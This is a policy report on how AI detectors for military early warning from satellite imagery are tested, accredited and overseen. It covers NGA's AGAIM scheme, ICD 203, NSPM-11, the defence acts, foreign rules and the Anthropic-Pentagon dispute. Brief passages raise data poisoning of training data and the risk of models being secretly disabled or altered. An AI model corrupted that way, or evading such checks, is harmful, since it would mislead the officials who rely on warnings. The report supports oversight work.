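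Together these substitutes can support a modest claim, such as this invented one: "The system finds at least 90 per cent of pontoon convoys in daylight and clear weather. In 18 months of silent running across eight countries it raised two false alarms. Nobody has tested it on an invasion." This would be more useful to a minister than a single accuracy figure. With only two false alarms in 624 country-weeks, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent a week in each country.

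### AGAIM, the accreditation scheme at NGA

In September 2024, NGA launched a pilot that addresses part of this list, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, told reporters that the point was to "make sure these are good models", because positive identification determines whether the United States gets a target right or has to apologise. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reported that the pilot was to cover both traditional computer vision and generative AI, and that he hoped it would lead to common standards across the Pentagon. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) reported that he also wanted anyone who touched the agency's code to understand that "we're staying principled".

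The scheme mainly examines how a team works. According to NGA (2024), accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". A reviewer could discover that a supplier had tested its detector on the training pictures, or had no pictures of snow. The agency's chief AI officer runs the scheme alongside a training course for people who write or use the agency's AI. They sign a pledge to do so responsibly. NGA says the aim is to ensure the "reliability, safety and trustworthiness" of the models.

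By 2026 the pilot had grown into a campaign, which deputy director Brett Markham promoted in his May speech to industry. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that it would run until 21 July. Companies put their computer-vision models through a 90-day process, and SpaceNews noted that those with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for contracts. This encourages suppliers to take part, but it also gives them a reason to improve their models only on what the reviewers check.

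NGA's public descriptions of AGAIM include no minimum recall, limit on false alarms or calibration test, although the documents it gives to suppliers may. The public descriptions also don't state whether an accreditation lapses when the supplier updates the model. Ninety days is long enough to review documents and run a detector on archived pictures from every season, but too short for a live trial of warning, because even 90 days without a false alarm would show only that false alarms occur on fewer than about 3 per cent of days.

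The scheme also accredits models, which are only one part of a warning system. An accredited aircraft detector could feed a baseline that adapts too fast, or send its alerts to an analyst with one minute to check each one. The British proposal from Hughes and colleagues would deal with this better. A central programme would set minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known biases. Each organisation would then test whether a system suited its own problem, so an agency watching Norland would have to show that the detector worked there. The central programme would accredit the organisation's way of testing.

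*Pathway to AI Readiness*, a more general checklist from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, asks teams whether their models meet "mission-critical criteria for performance, robustness, and auditability". The question is sensible, but a team can answer yes without having tested anything unless someone has first turned the criteria into numbers.

### Could machine output meet the standards for human analysts?

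American analysts already have written standards for what they tell leaders. Researchers at the National Intelligence University recount that the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly express their uncertainties, and a 2007 directive turned this into rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version, *ICD 203, Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has since amended it. It contains nine standards of "tradecraft", meaning professional method. An alert about Norland's airfield would have to do a good deal to meet six of them.

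| Standard in ICD 203 | What it would mean for an alert that 24 aircraft are present |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources and methods | Give the age and sharpness of the picture, the detector's record in that season, and the chance of decoys |
| Explain uncertainty | Give a tested probability that the count is right, and the likeliest reasons it could be wrong |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Keep apart "24 boxes above the threshold", "24 aircraft" and "Norland is reinforcing" |
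| Analyse alternatives | Consider an exercise, a storm at another base, or duplicate boxes |
| Explain changes in judgement | Show whether aircraft arrived or engineers replaced the detector |
| Make accurate judgements | Keep a record of past alerts and what followed |

The other three concern relevance, clear argument and useful visuals. An alert with a short text and a crop of the picture could meet them fairly easily. Current detectors supply little of what the table lists, so software engineers or analysts have to add it.

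"Confidence" means different things for a model and for an analyst. In ICD 203, likelihood describes an event, while confidence describes how good the basis for the analyst's judgement is, and analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A model's confidence score is neither of these. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.94 to a missile launcher in a two-week-old satellite picture. If the score is well calibrated, a launcher was very probably there when the picture was taken, but the analyst may still have low confidence in any judgement about where it is today.

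ICD 203 also ties words to percentages, but its scale is poorly suited to rare attacks. The lowest band, 1 to 5 per cent, is "almost no chance" or "remote". In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance of an attack that week from 0.1 to 4.5 per cent. The scale has no term for 0.1 per cent, and 4.5 per cent falls under "almost no chance", so the words alone would make a 45-fold increase in risk sound reassuring. For alarms of this kind, an agency should give the percentages before and after the alarm as well as the words.

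Human analysts don't always follow the scale either. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that very few used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that an agency would have to check how people describe machine output in practice.

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, worked out what two of the standards would require of a generative AI tool. In one of his examples, a surveillance team follows an espionage suspect. The tool should report that the driver ran stop lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street before it describes the driving as evasive, and it should cite a source for that interpretation. A vision-language model could follow the same rule by describing rows of tents beside a road before it labels them a field hospital.

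McMahon would amend ICD 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their evidence. But his amendment deliberately leaves out the large volume of data that machine learning may have processed earlier. That earlier stage, which includes a detector's aircraft count, is the one that most needs a standard when AI is used for warning. McMahon acknowledges that an analyst may not know that AI helped produce the findings she is using.

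The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require a label that names the model, the task it performed and a person who can answer questions about its performance. The label would have to stay attached as the product moves between agencies. The requirement covers intelligence that could inform lethal targeting, so it might not apply to an alert that only concerns warning.

There is still no settled way to check machine output against the standards. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the intelligence agencies' directive on AI, refers questions of analytic bias to ICD 203, which McMahon notes does not explicitly address technology. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks researchers how to verify that a language model's summaries comply. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article in a CIA journal,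 warns that reviewers must now judge the credibility of work partly produced by a machine.

Like AGAIM, ICD 203 focuses mostly on method. Agencies review whether an analyst described her sources and considered alternatives, but the directive doesn't require them to publish how often she was right. There are good reasons to demand error rates from software even when they aren't demanded from people. Every copy of a detector makes the same mistakes, and software can work through 30,000 test pictures overnight, which no analyst could do.

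A strict standard for machines alone could also do harm by keeping out a system that misses fewer launchers than the people now doing the job. Agencies can avoid this by testing analysts and software on the same pictures, including winter scenes and decoys, under the same time limits. If analysts find 60 per cent of the launchers in snow and the software finds 70, requiring 95 per cent before the software can be used would leave more launchers unseen.

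## Who sets these requirements, and are they enforced?

The main published American rules require agencies to test their AI, but none sets a minimum recall or a limit on false alarms for a warning system. The agencies that use the software mostly decide for themselves what counts as a pass. Britain also relies on internal policy, the European Union's AI law exempts national security, and China has published very little about how its armed forces check such systems.

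### Two presidential memorandums

In October 2024 the US president set common rules on AI for the defence and intelligence agencies in a memorandum, NSM-25 (Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). An accompanying framework banned some uses, and two of the bans affected warning. Agencies could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without telling the reader, or remove people from actions critical to informing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it, although their chief AI officers could waive these steps.

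President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders agencies to test them. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which would cover a tank detector used in snow for the first time. But it doesn't specify how far performance may fall before the detector fails the test.

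The memorandum leaves such details to later documents. Officials had until 3 September to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, and until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. Those methods could matter more to a warning system than anything in the memorandum, for instance if they required separate results for each season. But officials need to publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

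NSPM-11 itself does not require a label on a product that no person has checked. NGA can choose to keep its "machine-generated GEOINT" border, and the later policy or the annex may restore the old rule.

Suppliers face clearer penalties than agencies do. Officials must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Any exception can last at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House within 30 days. Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for respecting the law and civil liberties, but the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that deploys a badly tested detector. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government over a breach.

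Observers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens control of AI. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses its commitments to civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) groups the memorandum with a June order on AI security and sees a more cautious, "custodial" government. Each view fits part of the text, because the president dropped the list of banned uses for agencies but tightened control over their suppliers.

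### Directives, principles and a strategy for speed

The US intelligence agencies adopted six principles of AI ethics in 2020. Ewbank (2024), in *Role of AI in USIC*, lists the agencies' main aims, including respect for human rights, accountability, avoiding bias and stronger oversight. An official can cite these aims when asking who is accountable for a missed military build-up, but they don't specify whether a detector that finds 30 per cent of the tanks in snow is good enough.

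ICD 505, the agencies' directive on AI, and ICD 203, their standards for analysis, are binding internal rules. NSPM-11 requires agency heads to bring all their guidance into line with it and to review that guidance every year. NSPM-11 doesn't list the "associated guidance" that it cancels, so the public can't tell exactly which older instructions remain in force.

The Pentagon's own strategy, issued by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026, puts more weight on speed. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Alignment here means that a system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). For a warning system, the strategy mainly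 adds pressure to deploy it sooner.

No one appears to be enforcing even the strategy's own timetable. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon missed its deadline for the first demonstrations, which should have shown whether the new approach was producing usable systems, and has not commented on their status.

The rules for weapons are firmer. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first use. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. But a program that counts Norland's aircraft and alerts an analyst isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, even if a president later acts on the count.

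CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change could bring some targeting software under the directive but would still leave out software used only for warning. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to rewrite the directive. On 16 September Oliverio still cited the 2023 version, so the rewrite may be late.

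### What Congress has required

Congress has set the most specific public deadlines, in the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025 (Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to write a standard way of assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The depth of each assessment is to depend on the risk of the final use, which is the right principle for warning. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and left important terms undefined.

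The timetable is slow. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028, just over two years after the act became law, to assess its major systems. If a supplier updated its detector every month, the Pentagon could use about 24 versions before it had to assess any of them.

The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon. The Maven Smart System, with more than 100,000, qualifies. A warning tool used by 40 people on a watch desk would not, even if its alerts went to the president. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, and want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems.

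Another section of the act requires a security framework that covers insider threats, corrupted training data (data poisoning) and tampering. The Pentagon must make suppliers follow it through their contracts. It must also weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow development, and the January strategy gives some idea of which it will favour.

The act also required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026 to prepare a policy on advanced AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline. It didn't have to announce the committee, so this doesn't prove a breach, but it shows how little the public can learn about compliance. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing in a letter that March.

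Drafts of the next defence act went further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, would require military AI systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems worked in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Liang notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. These were committee drafts, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

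| American rule | Who checks an agency | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Agency heads and the White House | No stated penalty for the agency |
| Intelligence directives and ethics principles | The agencies, ODNI, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees | Internal correction, a critical report or a hearing |
| January 2026 strategy | The defence secretary's office | No public consequence for the missed demonstrations |
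| Autonomous weapons directive | Senior Pentagon officials | Refusal of approval, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver; Congress must hear of a waiver within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act | The congressional defence committees | Letters, hearings and, if Congress chooses, limits on money |

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has a detailed defence policy on AI rather than a dedicated law. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires named senior officials to take responsibility for AI and teams to assess risks throughout a system's life. It covers the ministry's own imagery analysts. If a team breaks the policy, the ministry can stop the project, but the policy gives outsiders no way to force it to.

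Britain's independent Investigatory Powers Commissioner checks how the intelligence agencies use powers such as interception and the collection of bulk personal data. Photographing a foreign airfield from space doesn't require an interception warrant, so most image-based warning falls outside the Commissioner's work. A parliamentary committee can question the agencies in private. The accreditation scheme that Hughes and colleagues recommended would add a common technical check, which neither body provides.

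The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A company could therefore sell an aircraft detector to a member state's intelligence service without meeting the Act's requirements for that use. If the police later used the same detector in ordinary law enforcement, the Act could apply. National laws and human rights law still bind the intelligence service, but they give little guidance on how many aircraft its detector may miss.

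China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not tools that an organisation develops and uses internally. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, China called for human control over military AI, but a diplomatic paper doesn't show how its forces test a detector. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and no independent court or legislature publishes reviews of their systems. Pierson writes that the faster fielding she describes makes systems less transparent and interpretable.

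NSPM-11 asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It offers no evidence, and orders the intelligence agencies to collect more on how other countries govern AI. The public record is not enough to determine whether China has strict internal tests that it keeps secret or hardly any tests at all.

### Who can check a secret system?

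There is a good reason for secrecy here. If NGA published a table showing that its detector missed most tanks in snow, Norland would know to move its tanks when it snows. But the same secrecy prevents independent researchers from finding such a weakness, and it lets an agency call a system accurate without giving a figure.

Officials with security clearances can still investigate. Inspectors general can demand records, and congressional committees can hold closed hearings. But they usually act after a complaint or a failure, so a missed build-up may go uninvestigated if no attack follows. They also need someone to have kept logs, and experts who can interpret them. A committee told that a model passed its tests learns little unless it also asks which seasons and sensors the tests covered.

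The oversight rules fit AI poorly. Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that American rules for intelligence data treat information as separate items that agencies can tag, trace and delete, and argues that AI models break this assumption. For example, an agency might train a detector on a million pictures and later learn that it had no right to keep 1,000 of them. It could delete the files, but this would not undo the changes they made to the detector during training. An inspector who checked only that the files were gone would miss this.

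Opacity also worries some users. Kinney, an official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the "black box problem", the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reached its answer, had "held us back" with certain capabilities (GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value*). This is evidence that at least one agency turns some systems down, which outsiders would not learn from the published rules.

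Agencies could publish how many models they tested in a year, how many failed and how many went into service under a waiver without helping an adversary. Norland could not learn from these numbers which detector is weak in February.

### Field first or test first?

Pierson argues that the United States is short of fielded systems, not of oversight. She compares it to France in 1940, which had more and in many respects better tanks than Germany but lost in six weeks because Germany had reorganised its army around radios and a new way of fighting. She would give each computer-vision project an operational sponsor, criteria for moving into regular use and an end date. Projects that failed the criteria would lose their funding. Software would search images first by default, and scanning by hand would need a justification.

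She is right that models become less accurate if they aren't updated after approval. Maven's detection scores collapsed in Ukraine and began to recover only after retraining. Pierson adds that secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the pictures they would need to retrain a model when an adversary changes its equipment. The article in War on the Rocks similarly calls "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for generative models because they change so often.

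The evidence for a shortage of fielded systems is weaker. By officials' figures, automated tools do about 30 per cent of NGA's basic analytic work, and the Maven Smart System has more users than many armies have soldiers. There may well be a shortage of warning systems, but warning is also where the technical problem is hardest. France's defeat shows that slow adoption can be disastrous, but it is one case, chosen because it fits the argument. The Soviet Union, by contrast, rushed its missile-warning satellites into service, and within months they falsely reported five American missile launches.

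The many rules have produced little independent measurement. The Pentagon doesn't have to complete its first assessments of major systems until 2028, and no agency has published an error rate for a warning system in service. Pierson herself writes that there is "limited doctrine" for handling confidence scores, uncertainty and audits, and that organisations fall back on manual review because they lack justified confidence in the software. That lack of confidence is as much a reason for more testing as for faster fielding.

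Those who want more testing first should also weigh the harm of delaying better software. An agency can't know that the software is better until it has compared it with its analysts, but the comparison may take weeks rather than years. Critics of secrecy can't conclude that agencies skipped tests just because none were published.

Pierson wants to hold commanders accountable for outcomes rather than process. This might work for targeting, since strikes are frequent and investigators can examine the results. It works badly for warning, because most officers will finish a posting without any attack to predict, so a commander with a useless system would have the same record as one with an excellent system. For rare events, checking the process is often the only way to find a bad system before it misses an attack.

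The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Pierson calls for permanent facilities to retrain and test models using negative examples, unusual cases and data from several sensors, and wants each approval to require performance monitoring. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI* argues for proof before trust but also opposes slowing adoption. Its first recommendation is that agencies list every AI system in use, the data it handles and the decisions it affects.

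People still disagree about how much testing an update needs before anyone relies on it. If a supplier improves its detector monthly and each review takes 90 days, two or three newer versions will be waiting when the review ends. An agency could instead approve the updating procedure along with the model. A new version that passed its tests overnight could then start sorting images the next day. Alerts meant for a head of government would still come from the old version until a side-by-side trial was complete. This would give Pierson her updates without asking a president to rely on untried software.

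### What a supplier may forbid

Companies can restrict military and intelligence use through their contracts, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far those restrictions hold. Anthropic refused to allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Searching satellite pictures of a foreign army was not one of the uses Anthropic refused.

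On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands (cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*).

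The courts have split. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

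On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

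MeriTalk reported in April that two earlier, conflicting rulings had shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but left other agencies free to use its model. The later rulings point to much the same division. NGA, unlike the CIA, is part of the Pentagon, so the two agencies could face different rules about the same software even when studying the same airfield.

The government's main argument is about control. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that accountable officials must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The danger is real for early warning, because a detector that stopped working in a crisis could leave leaders unprepared. But the majority opinion quoted by Reuters refers to the "prospect" of models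 shutting down, not to a case where Anthropic had shut one down.

Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. But voters can't remove a company's executives, and companies change their policies. Google left Maven in 2018 and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in 2025.

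The government's lawyers told Judge Lin's court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). If that is true, it also complicates the government's own plans, because it applies to every supplier's large model, including those sold without restrictions. The Pentagon couldn't check a model for hidden limits or hidden faults by inspecting its internals, so it would have to rely on testing how the model behaves and keeping a fallback.

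NSPM-11 now directs agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Whoever wins in court, this should help people who run warning systems, because an agency can retest an update only if it knows about it.
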